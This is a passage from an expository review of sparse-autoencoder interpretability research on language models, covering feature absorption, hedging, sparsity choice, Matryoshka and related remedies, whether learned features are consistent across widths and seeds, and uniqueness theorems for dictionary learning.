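Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They worked mainly with the small language model Gemma-2-2B and its Gemma Scope SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activation vectors carries the information. They then looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe.

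One such latent, in an SAE on layer 3, appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's activations that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1.) The latent was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the language model could spell that word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent specific to variants of "short" was active instead.

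The "short" latent contained some of the missing information. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as that of the "starts with S" latent, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the "S" direction. Switching the "short" latent off sharply reduced the language model's preference for the letter S. When the "S" direction was first removed from that latent, switching off the rest had no significant effect. So the language model was using the general "S" direction on the word "short", as it did on other words, but the SAE represented that direction in the "short" latent instead of the "starts with S" latent.

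In a toy version, a parent and a child feature were enough to produce this. The same researchers had found that an SAE with four latents recovered four independent features. They then changed one thing, making the second feature (the child) occur only when the first (the parent) was present. The parent was present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. The SAE again learned the correct direction for the parent, but the parent's latent was silent whenever the child was present, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions. The other two features were still recovered correctly. In another run, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, and a weaker form of the same pattern remained.

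Chanin and colleagues defined the absorption rate as the number of words where another latent has taken over representing the letter, divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including ones they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. The rate rose with SAE width and with sparsity. The rate probably understates the problem, since it counts a word only if the main latents for its letter do not activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes their place.

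They did not regard all splitting as a defect. One SAE had separate latents for words beginning with a capital L and words beginning with a lowercase l. Both are easy to recognise, so a researcher who wants all words beginning with that letter can use the two together. Absorption is worse because it is hidden. The inputs that most activate the "starts with S" latent all start with S, so looking only at those inputs doesn't reveal the S words that the latent misses.

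### Small dictionaries have their own errors

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that using a narrow dictionary to avoid absorption can cause another problem, called hedging. When an SAE has too few latents for all the features, and the features are correlated, a latent that mainly follows one feature also picks up part of another.

A single latent and two features are enough to produce it. In one of their examples, the parent occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with its child in 10%. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child completely, and the average squared error is 0.10. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards the child, the error rises a little on inputs with the parent alone but falls by more on inputs with both, so the average drops to 0.07. Training therefore produces a latent for a mixture of the two, even though the language model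 in this example has no such feature.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | wider | narrower |
| Features affected | a parent and its child | any correlated features |
| Latents available | one for each feature | too few |

Correlation can also be negative. If two features rarely occur together, a latent for one may include a small negative amount of the other.

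To measure hedging in SAEs for language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. For comparison, they trained an unextended copy on the same data. If the old latents had included parts of features that the new latents now represented, the old latents' directions should shift as those parts moved out. The directions shifted more than expected by chance. The effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested.

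This weakens the idea that a small dictionary faithfully summarizes a large one. A latent for mathematics in a small SAE may include some algebra and topology only because those subjects often accompany mathematics and have no latents of their own. When a wider SAE replaces it with narrower latents, both the old latent and the new ones may be distorted.

### The wrong sparsity also gives the wrong features

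Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE with a different value learns the wrong directions. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a choice between a simpler description (lower L0) and a more accurate one (higher L0), and they compare SAEs by plotting accuracy against L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with artificial data made from five features, with an average of two present at a time. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They started a second SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, from the correct solution, but training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first. When they made the correlations negative, those latents took on a negative amount of the first feature instead. They suggest that in a language model,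 a latent for French poetry might in this way contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. The researchers set L0 to 5 and compared the dictionary that the SAE learned with the true one, which they had specified. Every latent in the learned dictionary was wrong, yet its squared error was 2.73, against 4.88 for the true dictionary. When so few latents can be active, mixtures reconstruct the data better than the real features do. A plot of error against sparsity would therefore have favored the wrong dictionary. An L0 of 18, which was too high, also led to mixing, but many latents were still correct.

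In the toy data, latents overlapped least, on average, when L0 was correct, which suggests a way to estimate the correct L0 for a language model. On Gemma-2-2B, this estimate agreed with the L0 at which small groups of latents best detected known concepts. By this standard, most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. The toy result is firm because the researchers made the features and so knew the correct L0. The Gemma result assumes that there is a true set of features, with a true average number present, so it cannot show that such a set exists. If one does, the result gives a reason to prefer some SAEs over others.

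### Three attempts to keep the general latent

If the loss causes splitting and absorption, a different loss might prevent them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. In their largest experiment the smallest dictionary consists of the first 2,048 latents, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation vector without help from the latents outside it, and training minimises the sum of their errors:

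loss = Σₘ ‖x − (b + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖²

The sum runs over the nested sizes m. (The full loss has a further term to keep latents from falling out of use.)

Suppose the smallest dictionary includes the latent for mathematics, but only larger ones include the latent for algebra. On an algebra text with both features at strength 1, the smallest dictionary misses only the algebra part, so its error is 1. If the mathematics latent were inactive and the algebra latent represented both features, the smallest dictionary would miss both parts and its error would be 2. The full dictionary would be equally accurate either way, so only the nested errors keep the mathematics latent active.

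Bussmann and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with known parent and child features. An ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost exactly. They then tried it on a small language model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specialised latents for those names and also a latent for female names that still responded to them.

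They compared the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number vary between inputs. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, and BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activation vectors slightly less well, accounting for 70% of their variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

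Bussmann and colleagues conclude that these problems are artefacts of the training objective, and the measurements support this for first letters. However, the nested method's inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption but more hedging, and that changing the weight of each level can improve the balance but does not remove either problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee that separate training runs will learn the same features.

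Jin and colleagues keep a single dictionary and add a penalty that looks across many inputs at once. For pairs of latents with similar directions, it takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations over a batch of inputs, and adds the two results. The effect is easiest to see with 100 mathematical texts, 20 of them about algebra, and all strengths at 1:

| | Separate latents | Algebra latent has absorbed mathematics |
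|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations (L1) | 100 + 20 = 120 | 80 + 20 × 1.41 ≈ 108 |
| Sum of square roots over the batch | √100 + √20 ≈ 14.5 | √80 + √40 ≈ 15.3 |

The ordinary penalty favours absorption here, while the new one favours separate latents. The method, called C2R, also weights the new penalty by how similar the two directions are, so it leaves unrelated latents alone. The proof that the penalty discourages absorption depends on a condition about how strong and frequent the two features are, and this condition held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs checked.

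They measured these absorption rates at an L0 of 100:

| Language model | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | C2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

On Gemma, C2R preserved the language model's predictions slightly better than the Matryoshka SAE did, though the scores were close (0.963 and 0.960 out of 1). The Gemma results may not generalise, because on Qwen even the ordinary SAE had almost no absorption. The experiments also provide little evidence about splitting, since all three methods needed only about 1.1 latents per letter on Gemma, which left hardly any splitting to reduce.

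A third approach builds the hierarchy into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives each latent below the top level a parent and lets it be active only when its parent is. A latent for algebra, for example, could then never be active in place of its parent. On GPT-2 Small, with 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, but the rigid structure left many latents that were never active.

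Cao and colleagues also found that co-occurrence is a poor guide to which latents belong together. One of their latents was active on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it was also always weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". The usual test therefore counted a latent for those two words as its child. To exclude such pairs, they added a second requirement, that the parent's direction must help to reconstruct the child's concept. Their Tree SAEs contained many more pairs that met both requirements than the other SAEs. But Tree SAEs are built to produce parents and children, so finding a tree in their output is weak evidence that the language model organises its features as a tree.

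### Are the finest latents the real ones?

Feature splitting has two interpretations. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the finest latents are closest to the features the language model really has. On this view, algebra and topology are separate features with similar directions, and the mathematics latent in a small SAE is a blurred version of both. On the second interpretation, the fine latents are composites produced by the pressure for sparsity. The language model has a feature for mathematics and further features that mark a text as algebra or topology, and each fine latent combines the mathematics feature with one of these. The same pressure can merge features that are not parent and child, such as a colour and a shape that often occur together.

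The two readings differ on which concepts would be primitive. On the first, ALGEBRA could be primitive in the language model, and MATHEMATICS need not be one of the model's concepts. On the second, the concept that the algebra latent stands for is complex, and MATHEMATICS is one of its parts.

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Split latents have similar directions, which would be true whether they stood for similar features or each contained the same general feature. The base64 latents have different effects on the output, which shows that the language model distinguishes digits from letters in such strings. It could do so with one feature for digits in base64, or with a feature for base64 and another for digits. Researchers had not planned to find the latent for encoded text, but its discovery shows only that the model distinguishes base64 that encodes text from other base64.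 The model could do this with a separate feature or with an addition to a general one.

The toy experiments are a reason not to take the first reading for granted, because the SAE merged a parent and child that the researchers knew were separate features. An SAE would therefore show splitting or absorption whether or not the fine latents were real. The remedies don't establish the second reading either, because each changes the SAE's loss or structure in a way that favours general latents. They show that an SAE can keep a general latent while losing little accuracy, which would be surprising, but not impossible, if the general latent matched nothing in the language model.

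The experiment on the word "short" is better evidence because it tested the language model and not just the SAE. Removing the general "S" direction from the "short" latent eliminated that latent's effect on the spelling answer, so the model was using something more general than a feature for the whole word. The second reading is right for that case. But spelling is an unusual subject, because all words that start with S share the same property and the task depends only on that property. Algebra and topology share something much less definite, and the language model may or may not have a separate feature for it.

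## Do different dictionaries of one network find the same features?

If a network has one definite set of features, SAEs trained on the same layer should find roughly that set, whatever their width or random initialization. Researchers have checked this by comparing SAEs of different widths and by training the same kind of SAE several times.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set is equally good), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (none of its members divides into smaller features). If Bricken and colleagues are right that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain the "true features", wider SAEs should come closer to a canonical set. Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents from one SAE to another, and atomicity by breaking latents into parts.

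### Moving latents between dictionaries

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness with a method called stitching, which adds the contribution of a latent from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now counted twice. Such a latent is called a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace similar latents in the smaller SAE instead of being added to them.

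Trying every combination would take too much computing, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 Small, a latent usually reduced the error if its similarity to the closest latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and tended to increase it otherwise. For two SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, they set the threshold at 0.4. The threshold for treating a latent as new information is therefore a rule of thumb that differs between models.

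One latent in the GPT-2 dictionary of width 1,536 is active on the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches at width 768 have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error is 3.29 where the "make sure" latent is active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error differs less, at 2.52 and 2.23. By the 0.7 rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel, and adding all of them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

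Leask and colleagues linked each remaining latent to every latent in the smaller SAE with a similarity above 0.7, then swapped whole linked groups. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. By alternating additions and swaps, they gradually turned the SAE of width 768 into one of width 12,288, and the error fell along the way.

So the smaller SAEs were incomplete. A wider SAE might still be complete, and Leask and colleagues did not study SAEs as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Their results are stronger evidence against the idea that latents are atomic. Besides ordinary feature splitting, they found latents in the larger SAE that each resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if the larger SAE had combined them.

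### Blue squares

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. Two dictionaries can describe its activation vectors:

| | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | red, green, blue, circle, square, triangle | red circle, red square, and so on for every pair |
| Width | 6 | 9 |
| Active on a blue square | 2 (blue and square) | 1 (blue square) |

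If every feature that is present has the same strength, both dictionaries reconstruct the activation vectors perfectly. The large one uses one active latent instead of two, which training for sparsity favours, but it needs more latents in total. Ten colours and ten shapes would take 20 latents in the small dictionary and 100 in the large one, so only a wide SAE has enough latents to give each combination its own.

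This is feature composition, but it looks like feature splitting. The small dictionary has a latent for blue, which the large one replaces with latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles. In this network, blue is a part of all three combinations, but someone who saw only the two dictionaries might conclude that it was a rough summary of three real features.

Geometrically, blue can be seen either as a component of the three blue combinations or as a rough average of them. Suppose the six features have perpendicular directions of length 1. The direction for "blue square" then lies halfway between blue and square and has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just enough for the 0.7 rule to link it to both. The average of the directions for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles has a similarity of 0.87 to blue.

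The example also exposes a weakness in the 0.7 rule. An equal mixture of three perpendicular features has a similarity of only 0.58 to each. A latent for "large blue square" would therefore count as novel even if the dictionary already had latents for large, blue and square. Some of the 657 novel latents may be such mixtures, although the drop in error shows that as a group they added information.

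### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a meta-SAE, which learns to rebuild the directions of another SAE's latents instead of activation vectors. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, to rebuild the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. An average of four meta-latents were active for each direction, and the meta-latents accounted for 55% of the variance of the directions.

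The parts often made sense. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby had meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. A latent for the Android operating system had meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and, less obviously, Californian cities.

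GPT-4o-mini, a language model, was then given descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options described random latents, so a rough idea of the topic was often enough. The test shows that the meta-latents' descriptions fit those of the latents, but not that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those meta-latents.

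The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary small SAEs. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE of similar width and retrained the encoder, the fit worsened only slightly. They conclude that the latents of large SAEs are combinations of the latents of small ones.

The latents in small dictionaries thus have two roles that are hard to reconcile. In feature splitting they look like wholes that divide as the dictionary grows, while in the meta-SAE they look like the parts that make up the larger dictionary's latents. Peng and colleagues do the reverse of the meta-SAE decomposition, expressing the directions of smaller SAEs as combinations of directions from an SAE with 131,072 latents, which they use as stand-ins for atoms. Writing one dictionary in terms of another therefore doesn't establish which is more basic.

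The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained. For a typical direction of length 1, the explained part would have a length of about 0.74 (the square root of 0.55) and the remainder about 0.67, so the two are nearly equal. The remainder might result from the limits of a meta-SAE with few latents and only four active at a time, in which case a larger one might find the missing parts. But the remainder might also be specific to Einstein. The network would then have a feature for Einstein in addition to those for science, fame and Germany, and a list of the shared parts would omit it.

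Even the explained part does not have to consist of smaller features. Suppose a network had seven indivisible features, one for each day of the week, and any two of their directions had a similarity of 0.6. One meta-latent along their average would account for 66% of the squared length of each direction, even though the network had no feature for days of the week in general. A meta-SAE detects only that directions overlap, and overlap is no better proof of a shared component here than it was for split latents.

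How easily latents can be divided also depends on the SAE's training. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance of the directions in the largest BatchTopK SAE, but only 42% for a Matryoshka SAE of the same width. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains an SAE and a meta-SAE together, penalising the SAE for any direction that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. This makes latents harder to divide without changing the language model. A latent may therefore be easy to divide because of the SAE's training objective and not because of the network.

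Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they advise choosing a width to suit the task. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all.

### Training the same SAE twice

Researchers can also keep the width fixed and change only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026) did this for several language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, training each SAE on the same data in the same order.

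Two training runs can learn the same latents in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to match them. It pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other and makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They matched the latents once by their directions and once by their encoder weights, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of them. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

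Adding more training runs to the comparison only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would never have one, however many SAEs were added. Latents that were active more often were more likely to recur.

Some of the latents without partners still had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only that description, a language model correctly predicted 86.5% of the time whether the latent was active on an example. But the latent paired with this one in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. So a clear description doesn't guarantee that another run would find the same latent.

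Other studies report very different levels of agreement. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size and found a close match for 94% of latents. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studies how removing some of a language model's weights affects its SAE latents, reports close matches for fewer than 4% in both intact and pruned models.

| Source | SAE | Rule for a match | Latents matched |
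|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | ReLU, GPT-2 Small | closest direction has a similarity above 0.7 | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, Pythia 160M | same partner by direction and encoder weights, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, Llama 3 8B | same as for Pythia | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | TopK, several models | each is the other's closest, at a threshold of 0.7 | 1% to 4% |

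The matching rule probably explains little of this range, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same result when they matched each latent to its closest counterpart. The type of SAE matters more. They found that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Leask and colleagues had used ReLU SAEs, which were also smaller than Paulo and Belrose's.

Width is the most troubling factor for anyone hoping for canonical units, because wider SAEs agreed less with each other when everything else was equal. If greater width brought SAEs closer to one true set, we would expect them to agree more. A possible explanation that still allows for one true set is that wider dictionaries contain more latents for rare things, about which each run has less data.

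### Unstable latents in a shared region

An average level of agreement might mean that all latents are somewhat unreliable, or that some are reliable and others are not. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

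About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to the form of a text rather than its meaning. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically written descriptions of 39% of unstable latents but only 11% of stable ones.

Unstable latents, which vary from run to run, also mattered less to the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result back to GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are less active. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

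Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from one run occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and that the unstable latents from other runs lay largely in the same region. The researchers suggest that separate runs find the same region but divide it differently.

For example, one SAE might cover a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reconstruct every point in the plane using non-negative activations. But the closest directions from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual matching rule the SAEs have no latents in common.

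The researchers tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features their own directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs failed to identify those 20 features individually, even though they were real. An unstable latent therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks a definite feature in that region.

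In GPT-2, the shared region has many more dimensions than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents. A random region of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of any direction, so finding two runs in the same region is weaker evidence than in the toy case. The researchers say they have shown one way instability can arise and do not claim that it accounts for all instability.

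They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Very few of those latents were stable, although many received convincing automatic descriptions. This is some of the better evidence that SAEs find something real, because it shows that the stable latents depend on what the language model has learned and not only on its architecture or how SAEs work.

### Does more training data help?

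If runs disagree because training stopped too early, more data should bring them together. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference SAE that had seen 500 million. They used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2B, these shares of latents matched the reference:

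| Activation vectors | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

More data clearly helped, but the SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed the activation vectors nearly as well as the reference did. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case, in which reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the directions from different seeds were hardly more similar than those of random dictionaries. So low reconstruction error is poor evidence that an SAE has converged on particular features.

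The figures from Ghosh and colleagues may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of their three printed examples of matched latents, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random numbers.

Gerasimov and colleagues did vary the seed, and trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens. As they added data, the share of unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%. Their ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents even with ordinary amounts of data, but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of about the same sparsity.

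Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually find the same latents. One condition is that the training objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. If several dictionaries tie for best, an SAE could end up with any of them, even with unlimited data.

### Agreement is not the same as truth

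Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They pair the latents of two runs one to one and average the similarity of the pairs. With suitable choices, TopK SAEs for language models reached about 0.80, which shows that poor agreement is not inevitable. This does not directly contradict the figure of 30%, because that figure is the share of latents above a threshold, not an average.

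They also used artificial data to compare how closely runs matched each other with how closely they matched the true features. In one experiment, they trained SAEs with 160 latents to recover 80 features. Each SAE's best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Because there were twice as many latents as features, several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and each run learned a different selection. Comparing only the runs would therefore have underestimated how well each had recovered the true features.

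Agreement between seeds can also mislead. Training favors merging a parent feature with its child whatever the seed, so many runs could agree on a merged latent that matches no single feature. Song and colleagues also warn that consistent latents may still have plausible but wrong explanations. Seed experiments are therefore a limited test of whether canonical units exist. They show that one SAE's dictionary is not unique, but the network may still have a unique set of features that SAEs find imperfectly.

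### Three ways to be the same feature

All these comparisons assume that researchers can tell when two latents stand for the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three measures of similarity for latents j and k:

direction similarity = dⱼ · dₖ

activation similarity = E[fⱼfₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²])

causal similarity = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²)

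Here d is a latent's direction, with length 1, and f is its activation. E is the average over inputs, and e is the change in the network's output when one subtracts the latent's contribution from the activation vector. The measures compare the latents' directions, their activations across inputs, and their effects on the output.

These can disagree completely, even when an SAE rebuilds every activation vector perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues construct examples such as these, and the last column assumes that the later layers simply take weighted sums:

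| Two latents | Direction | Activation | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, but one is active when the signal is weak and the other when it is strong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular directions, always active together, and later layers respond only to their sum | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly parallel directions, always active together, and later layers ignore what the directions share | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

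In the last example, the two latents' directions share a large part, and a small extra part is added in one and subtracted in the other. The shared part has no effect on the later layers, so only the small part affects the output, and the two latents push the output in opposite ways.

The same problem affects ordinary feature splitting. Suppose a latent splits into four latents that all keep its direction, and each covers a quarter of its total squared activation. Each of the four has a direction similarity of 1 to the original, but an activation similarity of 0.5. A researcher comparing directions would say that the larger dictionary contains the original feature four times, while one comparing activations would say that it contains four narrower features.

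Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether similar latents from different SAEs have the same effect on a trained network's output. Li used two vision encoders, which turn images into vectors, and paired latents by direction across SAEs trained with different seeds. For each pair, Li removed each latent's contribution separately and compared the resulting changes in the output. A pair passed if the squared size of the difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first latent's change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the width. None passed when Li shuffled the partners.

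Many of these pairs had quite different directions, so the failures are not all cases of two latents with the same direction having different effects. Li found that a pair usually passed if its directions had a similarity of at least 0.96 and its encoder weights a similarity of at least 0.71. This rule was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in any setting. In these networks, latents with nearly identical directions and similar encoder weights therefore usually have the same effect.

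But 0.96 is far stricter than the usual 0.7. Li gives a formula for how much two latents differ in what they add to the layer, relative to the squared size of the first latent's contribution:

difference = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the direction similarity, ρ the activation similarity, and r the strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. Two latents with identical activations and a direction similarity of 0.7 differ by 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, above the limit of 0.25 that Li applied to the output. Studies that count latents as shared at a similarity of 0.7 may therefore include pairs that do different things in the network. They may also miss pairs that do the same thing along different directions.

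## Could there be one true set of atoms after all?

SAEs might disagree because each finds only part of a definite set of features, just as two incomplete lists of a country's towns can differ. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues made the strongest case so far for this explanation. They prove that if a network's vectors are sparse sums of features, then under certain conditions only one set of features describes them efficiently. They call the members of this set atoms and argue that SAEs of different widths find different portions of it. Leask and colleagues had taken the differences between widths as evidence against such a set.

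### When only one dictionary fits

Many different dictionaries can usually reconstruct the same vectors. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) stresses that even with noiseless data, the true dictionary can be identified only under strong assumptions. Mathematicians had found some sufficient assumptions before anyone trained SAEs on language models.

Suppose every text has two active features. The activations for texts about algebra in French all lie in the plane that contains the algebra and French directions, and those for texts about algebra in Korean lie in another plane. The two planes meet in a line, which is the algebra direction. Given enough texts, any other dictionary that uses two directions per text must reproduce the same planes, so it must contain the same line. The algebra direction can therefore be identified even though no text has algebra as its only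 active feature.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version for m features with at most k active at once. They assume that two different sets of strengths, each with at most k active features, never produce the same vector, and that there are enough examples of every combination of k features. Then any dictionary of m directions that rebuilds all the examples, using at most k directions for each, must be the original one, except for the order and scale of its directions. If the strengths are random, k + 1 examples of each combination are enough. Six features taken two at a time form 15 combinations, so 45 examples are enough. But 1,000 features taken ten at a time form about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, far more than any collection of texts could cover.

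Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that far fewer combinations can be enough. The main requirement is that the combinations containing a given feature share no other feature. For example, 100 features can be arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, with each row and each column as one combination. Each feature's row and column share only that feature, so 20 combinations suffice instead of 17 trillion. The theorem also allows for noise and for a dictionary that is too large. A dictionary with 110 directions would still recover at least 90 of these 100 features. However, the guarantee requires more than 100 trillion examples of each combination, so it shows what the data could determine in principle and is not a practical method.

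Features that never occur together can still meet this requirement. A shape is never both a circle and a square, for example, but comparing red circles with blue circles isolates the feature for circles. Nested features are a bigger problem, because if every combination that contains algebra also contains mathematics, no comparison isolates algebra.

### The atomic theory

Both theorems compare dictionaries of one fixed size, or nearly so, with a known limit on active features. For a language model, nobody knows either number. Peng and colleagues therefore compare dictionaries whose size and limit can both vary. They start from a postulate:

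f(x) = Az(x)

Here f(x) is the network's vector for input x. The M columns of A are vectors of length 1 that give the atoms' directions, and z(x) lists the atoms' strengths. Strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. This is the linear representation hypothesis with an explicit limit on how many features an input can have.

The postulate also requires the directions to be distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable. For some fixed number γ above zero,

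‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

Mathematicians call this a lower restricted isometry property. It uses 2K because two descriptions with K active atoms each can differ in up to 2K places. If both gave the same vector, A would map their difference to zero, and the inequality would force the difference itself to be zero. The three colour directions in a plane satisfy the condition for K = 1, with γ about 0.71. They fail it for K = 2, because equal amounts of red, green and blue add up to zero.

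The uniqueness theorem needs one more assumption, called richness. For every set of K atoms, some inputs must combine them in widely varying proportions. With two atoms, the strengths must spread over a plane, not just along a few lines.

A rival dictionary that meets the isometry condition, with m directions and at most k active, counts as efficient if at least one of these holds:

- It has the same size and the same limit (m = M and k = K).
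- It has a lower limit (k < K), whatever its size.
- It has fewer directions and less than twice the limit (m < M and k < 2K).

The theorem is that the atomic dictionary is the only efficient dictionary that reproduces f(x) exactly on every input, apart from the order of the atoms. Suppose there are 1,000 atoms and at most ten are active at once. Then no dictionary of any size can reproduce f(x) exactly on every input with at most nine active directions, and a dictionary of 999 directions must use at least 20 on some inputs.

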